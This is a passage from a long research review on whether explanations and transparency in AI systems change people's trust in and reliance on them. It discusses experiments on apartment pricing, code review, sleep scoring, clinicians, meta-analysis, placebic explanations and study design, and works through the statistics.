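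The table excludes first estimates within 15 percentage points of the AI's prediction, and the pooled result depends partly on that cutoff. Ahn and colleagues published their own pooled intervals for the three other cutoffs they tried, and only three of the six intervals for explanations exclude zero. With the registered cutoff of 5 points, the estimates shrink to about 0.05 for global explanations [−0.020, 0.126] and 0.08 for local ones [0.003, 0.149]. One possible reason is that a narrower cutoff includes more extreme weights, which increase the standard deviation and so make any effect measured in standard deviations look smaller. But all six estimates are positive, so a small effect remains more plausible than none. Both experiments used the same couples and the same AI, so pooling them gives a more precise estimate for that task but provides no evidence about other tasks.

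### Opposite effects that cancel out

An average effect can be close to zero even when people react strongly, if their reactions cancel out. Suppose that seeing the weights brings half of the participants $30,000 closer to the apartment model's predictions, because the formula seems sensible to them, and drives the other half $30,000 further away, because it seems crude to them. The average effect is zero, and an equivalence test would correctly find it negligible. But a designer would be wrong to conclude that the display makes no difference, because it changed how closely every participant followed the model.

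Opposite effects can show up in how spread out people's answers are. If the display moved everyone by the same amount, the spread would stay the same. If it moves people by different amounts,

variance with the display = variance without it + variance of the individual effects + 2 × covariance

The covariance measures whether the people who react most to the display are those who would have deviated most, or least, without it. If there is no connection, the covariance is zero and individual differences in the effect can only increase the variance. Researchers can check for such an increase with Levene's test, which compares the spread of groups much as other tests compare their averages.

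Such a comparison needs a lot of data. In the first apartment experiment, the standard deviation among people was roughly $80,000. Effects of $30,000 in opposite directions would raise it by only 7%, to about $85,000, while chance alone can easily produce a 10% difference between groups of 250. The effects would have to be around $50,000 in each direction to have an 80% chance of being detected. Equal spreads also don't prove that everyone reacted alike, because a negative covariance can cancel the increase.

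A difference in how much trust ratings vary can also be hard to interpret. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), ratings varied least among programmers who got full explanations and most among those who got little or no explanation, some of whom gave very low ratings. Full explanations may have mainly reassured people who would otherwise have been skeptical. The smaller spread could also result from the higher average trust in that group, since ratings bunch together near the top of a scale.

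Ahn and colleagues used the Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions and is sensitive to differences at the extremes, to confirm that feedback made reactions to the AI more extreme (p < .001). They did not report this test for explanations, so the small average increase with explanations could come from a slight shift in most people or larger shifts in both directions.

If researchers suspect that a particular trait matters, they can compare subgroups. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that when the AI was wrong, text explanations misled people without AI experience in 73.3% of cases, but people with experience in only 36.9%. Bar charts misled experienced people more often than text did, in 59.0% of cases. An average over both groups would hide that the riskier format depends on the user. However, researchers can't randomly assign AI experience,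 so another difference between the groups, such as age or education, might explain the pattern. Researchers who compare many subgroups will also find some differences by chance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published the data and code from all their apartment experiments. Other researchers could use them to replace the rough equivalence test with an exact one and to check whether the clear models made people's answers vary more than the black boxes did.

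## Studies in which explanations raised trust, and the pooled evidence

In other experiments, people reported clearly more trust in an AI system when it came with explanations. In most of these studies, each participant compared a version with explanations to one without and rated both on a questionnaire.

### Code reviews with and without reasons

Before a programming team adds a change to its software, someone usually reviews the change and accepts or rejects it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, 34 people with programming experience reviewed nine real changes to a public collection of Python programs, helped by the language model GPT-4o. They reviewed three changes with each of three displays, in random order:

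- *No explanation*: only the AI's recommendation to accept or reject the change.
- *Reasons*: the recommendation and a list of five to ten comments on the code, about 320 words in all.
- *Full explanation*: the same recommendation and comments, plus highlighted pieces of code that opened a longer explanation of each comment.

After each display, participants filled out the trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues, without the item about being wary.

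| Display | Average reported trust (1 to 5) | Decisions that matched the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Full explanation | 3.99 | 77.5% |

The display had a significant effect on trust (F(2,66) = 8.25, p < .001). It accounted for about 20% of the variance that remained after removing stable differences between people (partial eta squared = 0.2). When the researchers corrected for making three comparisons, only the difference between full explanations and none was significant. By a rough calculation from the published averages, that difference is 0.8 standard deviations, much more than the 0.23 by which the clear model raised people's confidence in the first apartment experiment.

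Some items on this scale can measure understanding instead of trust, but they don't explain the result. Ratings of the predictability of the AI's outputs hardly differed between displays (p = .24). The item that changed most was "I am confident in the [system]. I feel that it works well."

People followed the AI most often when they saw the reasons without the full explanation. The researchers suggest that the full explanation gave programmers more to object to. Participants had to justify each decision in writing, and every comment that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning came from someone looking at the full explanation. However, the difference in agreement with the AI between reasons alone and the full explanation could be due to chance (p = .06 after correction). Only the difference between reasons alone and no explanation was significant.

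The AI's recommendation always matched the change's outcome in the real project, so the experiment can't show whether explanations also raise trust in bad recommendations. The researchers also found a fault in the program that assigned changes to displays. It paired some sets of changes with certain displays more often than with others, so part of the difference between displays may come from the code in those changes.

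### Professionals reading sleep recordings

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professional sleep scorers do a task from their own work: marking arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in patients' overnight recordings. Each scorer used both a black-box AI that marked likely arousals and a transparent version that also showed how confident it was and which signals had influenced it.

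On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers' average trust was 8.8 for the transparent AI, 7.3 for the black box and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. Kraft and colleagues reported no significance test for these ratings, and the sample of eight people was very small. Even if seven of the eight had rated the transparent version higher than the black box, a simple test that counts how many people preferred each version would not be significant (p = .07).

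The study has advantages over larger ones because its scorers knew the task well and spent about five and a half hours on the study, including breaks. But the researchers required them to engage with the explanations, and working with the transparent AI took about twice as long as with the black box. A busy clinic might not give its staff that time, and the explanations can't affect their trust if they don't read them.

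One scorer trusted the AI too much, writing that it had "95% correctly marked." The AI found almost every arousal identified by a consensus of human experts, but only 35% of its marks matched that consensus. The figure was 62% when its marks were compared with clinical labels of the kind used to train it. When this scorer used the AI to check their own work, they accepted most of its suggestions, which raised their false marks from 156 to 236.

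### Explanations and the feeling of transparency

A larger experiment in which each person saw only one version gives a less clear result. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All saw an AI's recommendation, and 102 also saw a SHAP chart of the features behind it. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so it was wrong half the time. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

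The researchers report that transparency raised competence-based trust, the belief that the AI is good at its task. People who saw the charts rated the AI as slightly more transparent (coefficient 0.19, p = .006), and people who rated the AI as more transparent trusted its competence much more (coefficient 0.80, p < .001).

Random assignment supports only the claim that the charts made the AI seem more transparent. The researchers did not randomize perceived transparency. They measured it after the task, in the same survey as perceived competence, and people with a good general impression of the AI may have rated it highly on both. The charts also accounted for only about 5% of the variance in perceived transparency (r = .23).

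In the direct comparison, the correlation between seeing the charts and trusting the AI's competence was weaker, at .097. In a rough calculation, this is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.5 (p = .17). So Matschak and colleagues have shown that people who find an AI transparent also tend to trust it, but not that explanations made people trust it more.

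### Imagined decisions and automated machine learning

Two studies by researchers from IBM and their colleagues gave early evidence that people trust interpretable models more. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) had 320 people on Mechanical Turk each read about two decisions involving AI, one about a meal plan and one about a prison sentence. Half of the descriptions said that one could understand exactly why the model had made a decision by examining it, and the other half said that one could not. The researchers also randomly varied six other details, such as whether a person or the AI made the final decision.

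Participants rated the trustworthiness of the whole decision-making process at 2.4 out of 4 on average when the model was interpretable and 2.1 when it was a black box (F = 47.1, p < .001), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (partial eta squared = .07). Being able to find out how the model had been trained and tested made a slightly larger difference (2.4 against 2.0).

Participants in this study did not use a model or see an explanation, so their ratings reflect what they think of interpretability as an idea. Such opinions could affect whether courts may use this software. But people who read the black-box descriptions also learned that something was being kept from them, which users of a real black box are seldom told. One participant wrote of the missing information about training, "It makes me think they are hiding something." The difference in ratings may therefore come partly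 from suspicion of secrecy rather than from trust in a model that people understand.

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, studied software that builds machine-learning models automatically. They gave 20 students with machine-learning experience two packets of screenshots, each showing four models for approving loans. One packet contained the software's normal displays, including charts of the models' accuracy. The other contained the same displays plus either charts of the data or a diagram of how the software had combined the original features into new ones.

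Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 for the basic packet and 4.1 for the richer one (p < .001), a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Of the 20, 3 said they would deploy one of the models from the basic packet, and 16 said so for the richer packet. The answers were hypothetical, but they concern whether to adopt a model, which most studies of explanations don't cover.

The charts and the diagram raised trust by similar amounts. Yet when Drozdal and colleagues asked the same students to rank 27 kinds of information by their importance for trust, how the software had constructed features came 25th. Measures of the models' performance, which both packets included, came first. The students may have trusted the richer packet more because it looked more thorough, regardless of what was added.

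### Doctors and other clinicians

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues reviewed ten studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024). Five studies reported an increase and three no effect. In the other two, explanations could raise trust, but complicated or contradictory ones could lower it. The reviewers judged every study to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

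Counting results in this way gives a study of two physicians as much weight as one of several hundred. The studies with positive results also used very different questions. A survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan found that those who thought an AI's results were more explainable were more inclined to trust it. As with the car prices, this is a correlation between two opinions. In another study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people may misjudge what changed their minds, and wording the question that way encourages them to agree.

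The largest of the three studies that found no effect was an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 223 physicians, who read X-rays with and without annotations that explained the AI's advice. The annotations made non-radiologists more accurate (p = .042) but not more confident in their diagnoses (p = .280). Radiologists became neither significantly more accurate nor more confident. Confidence in one's own diagnosis is not quite the same as trust in the AI, but Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the annotations had little or no effect on trust either. The other two studies had 13 and 2 physicians, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

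*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 51 studies published up to November 2025, looks more favorable. Of its 33 assessments of trust, 24 found an increase, 7 had mixed results, 1 found no effect and 1 found a decrease.

However, the reviewers call this research "methodologically fragile." In some of the studies they included, clinicians rated an AI's explanations, but there was no comparison with an AI that gave none. If clinicians rate their trust in an AI with explanations at 4 out of 5, nobody can tell whether they would have trusted it just as much without them. Ud Din and colleagues also classify every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the sleep study. They found that showing clinicians which parts of an image influenced the AI often improves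 their opinion of it, but that the connection with their decisions is less clear.

Cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* agreed that explanations made an AI tool more valuable, but they didn't describe explanations as the main source of their trust. They said that trust develops gradually, as a system performs consistently and its users are trained on real cases. Researchers can't observe this process in experiments that last an hour or less.

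### The average over 90 studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The largest on this subject is by Atf and Lewis, who pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about .19 between explainability and trust. A correlation can be converted into a difference between two groups of equal size, measured in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = (2 × 0.195) / √(1 − 0.195²) ≈ 0.40

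A difference of 0.4 means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the group with more explainable AI reports more trust about 61% of the time. With no difference, it would be 50%.

The studies disagreed by more than chance can explain, which statisticians call heterogeneity. The usual measure is I-squared:

I² = variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + variance from sampling error)

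Here I-squared was 78%, which means that 78% of the variance in the results comes from real differences between the studies, such as who took part, what they saw and how the researchers measured trust. Sampling error accounts for the rest.

I-squared doesn't show how large those differences are. For that, the useful number is the variance of the true correlations, which was .009. Its square root, about .095, is their standard deviation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

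0.195 ± (1.96 × 0.095) = about 0.01 to 0.38

That is a range from almost no difference to about 0.8 standard deviations of trust, so the average of 0.4 is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital or bank. The range is also compatible with a true effect near zero in the apartment experiments.

The average can combine many kinds of correlation between explainability and trust, so it may not reflect the effect of adding explanations to an AI system. In the car-price experiment, for example, competence-based trust had a correlation of .77 with perceived transparency but .10 with actually seeing the charts. Both correlations come from the same 200 people, but only the smaller one compares randomly assigned groups.

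It can also be unclear whether explanations caused the trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who checked facts with an AI's help used its explanations more when they trusted it more (a correlation of .26), but they may have used the explanations because they already trusted the AI.

The average also mainly reflects reported trust, because 60 of the 90 pooled studies used questionnaires, which have their own validity problems. The other 30 used interviews or observation. Atf and Lewis also give inconsistent confidence intervals in their text and tables, so it is hard to say how precise the average is.

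Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of trust limited to randomized comparisons of the same AI with and without explanations. Such an analysis would show much more directly whether explanations affect trust, especially if it separated reported trust from reliance.

### Why some studies find an effect and others don't

The table compares the differences in reported trust from this section with those from earlier experiments. All the figures except the two for apartments are rough calculations from published averages, spreads or correlations.

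| Experiment | What each person saw | Participants | Difference in reported trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated machine learning | Both versions | 20 | 1.2 |
| Code review, full explanation against none | Both versions | 34 | 0.8 |
| Imagined decisions | Two written descriptions | 320 | 0.4 |
| Apartment prices, first experiment | One version | 1,250 | 0.23 |
| Car prices | One version | 200 | 0.2 |
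| Apartment prices, second experiment | One version | 750 | 0.07 |
| Student dropout | One version | 298 | about 0 |

The apartment figures show how much people's confidence in the model's predictions differed between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. The dropout figure is an average over people who decided before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

The largest differences in trust come from experiments in which people could compare an AI that gave explanations with one that didn't. People who have just used the version with explanations notice when the other lacks them, and may also guess that the researchers expect them to rate the one with explanations higher. Similarly, psychologists have found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to a scientific explanation makes it seem better mainly when people can compare texts with and without it.

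Another reason these experiments find significant effects more often is that they are more precise. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences between trusting and suspicious people cancel out. With separate groups, the code-review study would have needed about 63 people per group to estimate the difference between full explanations and none as precisely. But precision doesn't explain why the differences themselves are larger.

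The pattern in the table is suggestive, but the experiments also differ in their tasks, explanations and participants. To test it properly, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to see both versions and others to see only one. Comparing only the first display each programmer used would be a partial test, but with about 11 people per display, the result would be very uncertain.

The right study design depends on the decision it will inform. A hospital choosing between two products may have its doctors try both, and their preference could determine which one it buys. After the purchase, the doctors see only that version every day, so an experiment in which separate groups each see one version is a better guide to how much they will trust it.

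**Reported trust and reliance.** Some experiments measured both reported trust and reliance in the same people, which gives better evidence that explanations can affect the two differently. In the code-review experiment, people reported the most trust when they saw full explanations but agreed with the AI most often when they saw only the reasons. In the first apartment experiment, confidence rose slightly for the clear two-feature model, but reliance did not.

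Explanations can affect what people do as well as what they say. The list of reasons raised the programmers' agreement with the AI by 22 percentage points. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to be different for the AI to change its answer. Explanations that gave a range of values, such as an income between $40,000 and $50,000, significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. Explanations that gave a single value also increased it, but not significantly. Explanations do not always change reported trust, and they had no overall effect on it in the dropout experiment.

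**Imagined and real systems.** Whether the system is imagined can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The difference for imagined decisions is smaller than the two largest in the table, and both of those involved real AI output, although the students saw theirs only as screenshots. Still, people who only read about an AI have no predictions to judge it by, so a sentence about whether anyone can understand the model may affect their trust more than it would after an hour of use. No study here tested this by comparing descriptions with experience of the same system.

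The available studies don't show that expertise makes explanations more or less effective at raising trust. Programmers and sleep scorers reported more trust with explanations, while laypeople pricing apartments showed little change. But explanations had little effect on the trust of the 223 physicians reading X-rays, and the people who preferred interpretable models in imagined decisions were laypeople. Experts also tend to get different tasks and more detailed explanations, so even a consistent difference between them and laypeople would be hard to interpret.

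Some explanations give people new information about the case. The comments in the code-review experiment pointed out problems such as missing tests and inefficient steps. One sleep scorer liked the explanations because they showed signals that didn't fit on the normal screen. But the explanations in the dropout and dating experiments only highlighted or ranked facts that people could already see, and had little effect.

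This may be the most promising reason for the disagreement, but it is still a conjecture. People could also learn about the task from the apartment model's weights, which showed how floor area and bathrooms relate to price, but they relied on the model about as much without the weights. The counterfactual experiment is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the idea. If explanations worked by filling gaps in people's information, they should help most when information is missing. But the explanations with ranges increased reliance when people could see all the features, and not when the researchers hid important ones. People may need to check an explanation against the case before it persuades them.

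If added information does account for the positive results, they are weaker evidence for interpretability than they appear. A programmer who reads that a piece of code has no tests can confirm this by looking at the code, then reject the change without understanding anything about how the AI works. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a control group the same comments in a checklist that doesn't mention the AI's reasoning. None of the experiments in the table had such a group.

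## Why transparency may leave trust unchanged

People who saw the clear two-feature apartment model understood it better than people who saw a black box, but they did not rely on it more. They may have judged the model by its results instead of its workings. In other experiments, people may not have read the explanations closely, or may have found in them as many reasons for doubt as for confidence. People may also trust a model before anyone explains it, or the experiments may have been unable to detect a change. Each possibility has different consequences for designers. For example, a shorter explanation might help people who find reading too much effort, but not people who only care how often the model is right.

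### Judging a model by its results

Someone who has seen how a model's predictions turned out has direct evidence of its accuracy, so learning its formula may add little. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people use such evidence. In their first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions about whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

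The researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave others no accuracy figure. Each stated figure was true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that gave the same answers in all 40 cases. After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The table shows how much of the variance between participants the stated accuracy explained.

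| Measure | Before seeing the scores | After seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch rate | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The researchers' description of the model had a much smaller effect after people saw the scores, though it was still significant. In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the model scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half and gave everyone the same answers in the second half. People who had seen a better score switched to the model's answer more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90% (p < .001 for both).

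Yin and colleagues also explored what people compared the model's score with. In the first experiment, 146 people who had been told that the model was 60% accurate scored above 60% but below 80%. Their switch rate rose by 11 to 15 percentage points in the second half. This suggests that they compared their own score with the model's actual one, since comparing it with the stated accuracy should have led them to follow the model less. However, when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% scored only 55%, even people who had scored lower did not follow it significantly more.

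None of these participants saw how the model worked, so the experiments show that a model's results affect trust, but not that they affect it more than explanations do. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied both the accuracy of a classifier and how faithfully the explanations described it. Whatever the explanations were like, every classifier with 76% accuracy earned at least as much trust as those with 3%, and every classifier with 97% earned at least as much as those with 76%. At 97% accuracy, reported trust averaged 2.7 whether the explanations were faithful or not. Ahn and colleagues also found that outcome feedback had a larger effect than explanations.

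If people judge a model by its results instead of its explanations, explanations should matter more to people who have seen no results. The apartment experiments partly fit this prediction. Transparency slightly increased reliance in the third experiment, where people never saw how the model's predictions turned out, but not in the first two, where they did. However, the third experiment also differed from the first two in other ways. In the dropout experiment, nobody saw any results, and explanations still had no overall effect on reported trust or agreement.

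The dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues provide a more direct test because the researchers randomly assigned who got explanations and who got feedback. The rough pooled estimates for the effect of explanations are 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations without feedback and about 0.08 with it. The difference is in the predicted direction but far too small to distinguish from chance.

Some studies also suggest that people use information about accuracy poorly. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) detected no effect on reported trust when an image-detection system became more or less accurate over time. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people followed a deception detector more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, than when told nothing about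 its accuracy. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that analogies can make a stated accuracy easier to understand without improving how people rely on the system.

Researchers could test this explanation against the others by randomly varying whether people see the model's workings, whether they see its results, and whether those results are good or bad. If people who see results judge the model by those rather than by its workings, transparency should change trust only among people who have seen no results.

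### Explanations that people don't work through

Checking an explanation takes effort, and people may decide that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe this as a weighing of costs and benefits. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of five, and each correct answer earns a bonus of b. Someone who accepts every answer earns 0.8b per case on average, and someone who catches and corrects every mistake earns b. Checking therefore pays only if

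cost of checking < 0.2 × b

where the cost is what the person would pay to avoid the effort. An explanation encourages checking if it lowers that cost.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of a maze's four exits was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

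The highlighted path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in easy mazes (10 × 10 squares) or medium mazes (25 × 25), although the researchers had expected a difference in the medium ones. In hard mazes (50 × 50), where finding the exit without help takes a lot of work, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits.

Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to check. Some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to follow than a line on the maze. They accepted wrong exits more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

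These experiments concern reliance on wrong answers, and Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for instance by not telling people how accurate the AI was. A path through a maze is also an unusually useful explanation because people can use it to prove the answer wrong, whereas checking the apartment formula doesn't show them whether the price is right. The same reasoning may explain why a bonus made no difference in Yin and colleagues' first experiment, where half of the participants could earn up to $4 for correct answers on top of their $1.50 payment. Extra effort would not have told them whether the model was right about a couple.

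Lack of effort does not explain the apartment results well, however. People with the clear two-feature model could predict its output much better than people with a black box, so many of them must have used the formula. They may have done so because they were asked to guess the model's prediction, but the formula still changed people's estimates for the unusual apartments in the fourth experiment, which dropped that task.

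**Explanations without content.** If people don't examine explanations, an empty one might work as well as a real one. Psychologists call an empty explanation placebic, after the placebo in medicine. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies."

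Eiband and colleagues tried this with an app that recommended meals. Participants used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. The placebic version asked for her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version explained that the app used them to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs, and showed a certainty level for each recommendation.

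| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Even with such small groups, the difference in trust between the placebic version and no explanation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .005 in a rough calculation).

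Later studies give a less consistent picture. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people learned at what age to claim Social Security, the US public pension. People who got useful explanations later chose ages that were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for people who got placebic (empty) ones (p = .0025). Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with the AI. People who got placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who got none, so empty explanations did not have the benefit they seemed to have in the meal study.

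Empty or misleading explanations can also lower trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations.

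People may also fail to check evidence that looks checkable. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from an AI search engine. Adding references raised trust in the answers, and references with broken links or invented sources raised it just as much.

A placebo effect would explain why the content of an explanation doesn't matter, but it would explain why people with an explanation trust a model no more than people without one only if the second group also saw something that worked like a placebo. In the apartment experiments, the black-box groups saw a tidy list of facts about each apartment next to the model's prediction, which may have had this effect, but nobody has tested this.

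Researchers could test this account by giving people a real explanation, a placebic one or none, and varying the bonus for accuracy. If lack of effort is the reason, real and placebic explanations should have similar effects when the bonus is small and different effects when it is large.

### Reasons for confidence and reasons for doubt

Seeing how a model works can reassure one person and worry another. Suppose that people with a black box rate their trust at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and that seeing the workings raises trust by 0.3 for half of them and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half. The new average is

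(0.5 × 3.8) + (0.5 × 3.2) = 3.5

Opposite changes in trust can be hard to detect even when they don't cancel exactly. If trust rises by 0.3 for 60% of people and falls by 0.3 for the other 40%, the average rises by only 0.06. With a standard deviation of 0.8, researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group to detect that reliably. If they could tell in advance who would be reassured, they would need only about 110 such people in each group to detect the gain of 0.3.

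The experiment most often cited for mixed reactions is by Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016). The participants were 103 students in an online course who had written an essay, graded it themselves, and received grades from other students. An algorithm adjusted those grades for harsh or unreliable graders. Chance decided how much each student learned about this:

- *Low transparency*: the final grade, described as the grade from their peers.
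- *Medium transparency*: the final grade and a short account of how the algorithm corrected for bias and accuracy.
- *High transparency*: the same account, plus the individual grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Students then rated their trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted a student's expectations as violated if the final grade was more than two points below the grade the student expected. The last column in the table assumes that the two kinds of student were equally common, which seems roughly true based on the published test statistics.

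| Transparency | Expectations met | Expectations violated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.18 | 3.02 | 3.60 |
| Medium | 3.70 | 3.72 | 3.71 |
| High | 3.89 | 2.77 | 3.33 |

Transparency had no significant effect on trust on average (p = .42), but its effect depended on whether students got the grade they expected (p = .035). Between low and medium transparency, trust rose by 0.70 among disappointed students and fell by 0.48 among the others, so these changes nearly cancelled out.

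Kizilcec concluded that the explanation of the procedure restored trust among disappointed students, who had a reason to read it closely, and that transparency made no difference to the rest. He did not interpret the result as cancellation, and the data can't show which interpretation is right. In a rough calculation, the margins of error are about ±0.8 for the gain and ±0.6 for the loss, so neither is clearly different from zero. The results for high transparency don't fit cancellation, since trust was lower in both groups than with low transparency.

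The trust score also has a weakness, because one of its four questions was about how well students understood the grading. The study did not randomly assign which students would be disappointed, so those who overrated their essays may have differed from the others in ways that affected how they reacted to the explanation.

In Li and Aral's experiment, different kinds of transparency had opposite effects on trust. References raised trust in the AI's answers, whereas colored highlighting that indicated the AI's level of certainty lowered it, even when that level was high. Adding both features to a search engine might therefore leave trust unchanged.

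The apartment experiments are hard to reconcile with this explanation. People who could see the model's weight on bathrooms had a good reason to doubt its price for the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. Yet in the first two experiments, they corrected that price less than people who couldn't see the weight.

Researchers could run a better test without finding out who is likely to be reassured. They could build two models that give the same predictions for every test case, one with sensible weights and one with an obviously odd weight, such as a lower price for each additional room. They would then show each model either with its weights or as a black box. If people respond to the weights they see, transparency should raise trust in the sensible model and lower it in the odd one. For language models, researchers could vary the explanations instead. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered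 by LLM Explanations* (2026), some participants saw two explanations, which the researchers expected to make them more critical.

### Trust before any explanation

If people already trust a black box, an explanation can do little to increase their trust. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, studied this with a program called the E-meter. As participants wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, a gauge on the screen moved between negative and positive. They believed an intelligent algorithm was judging the mood of their writing, but the gauge moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction.

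The 12 participants gave the E-meter's accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate." Several tested it and were satisfied. One noticed that the gauge rose after the words "father" and "trust" and took this as a sign that it recognized positive words. Others made excuses for it when it was wrong, and one wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Three seemed to think it could sense how they really felt, beyond what they had written.

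This was a small pilot study, and the researchers changed the program between the first four participants. They had no comparison group, so the study can't show that people trusted the E-meter because it was described as intelligent. Some of the ratings may have been reasonable, since the gauge drifted toward either positive or negative and would end up on the right side for about half of the people who wrote mostly about one kind of event. The study does show that some people can find a system convincing when it has no ability and they know nothing about how it works.

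Other evidence suggests that trust usually has room to rise. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people who knew nothing about the model's accuracy followed it about as often as people who thought it was 60% or 70% accurate, and less often than people who thought it was 90% or 95% accurate. After seeing that it had scored 80%, people in all ten groups agreed with it more often than before. In the dropout experiment, average reported trust was slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Li and Aral found that people trusted the same information less when they believed it came from an AI than when they believed it came from an ordinary search.

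Transparency may have little effect on some people because they already trust the model. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) predicted that explanations supporting the AI's answer would help more if people saw them only when their trust was low than if they saw them every time. To test whether initial trust matters for transparency, researchers could lower trust in half of the participants, for example by describing the model as an untested prototype, and then show some people in each half how it works. If high initial trust explains why transparency usually has little effect, transparency should raise trust mainly among those who started with little.

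### Weak manipulations and blunt measures

The experiments may also have missed a real effect of transparency on trust. People may have learned too little from seeing the model's workings, or the measure of trust may have been too imprecise to detect a change.

Small effects shrink further at each step from understanding to trust to reliance. Suppose that an explanation improves understanding by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of understanding raises trust by 0.3. If trust affects reliance as strongly as the correlation of .25 in the dropout experiment suggests, and explanations affect reliance in no other way, then

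effect on trust = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

effect on reliance = 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04

Researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a higher correlation, .425, between trust and following the AI's advice. With that correlation, the effect on reliance would be about 0.06 standard deviations, still too small for any experiment described here to detect.

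Researchers can test whether an explanation taught people anything, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. Participants who saw the clear two-feature model did well on that test, so a failure to learn from the display can't explain why they didn't rely on the model more.

Passing such a check doesn't show that people learned how accurate the model is or thought about the formula when they made their own estimates. It also doesn't show that everyone understood the formula, since an average can improve when only some people do. The check may also change what people do afterwards, for example if their guess of the model's prediction becomes an anchor.

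Asking people whether they understood is a much weaker check. In the meal study, more people felt they understood the algorithm after placebic explanations than after real ones. In Shymanski and colleagues' experiment, test scores differed significantly between useful and placebic explanations, but ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not (p = .091).

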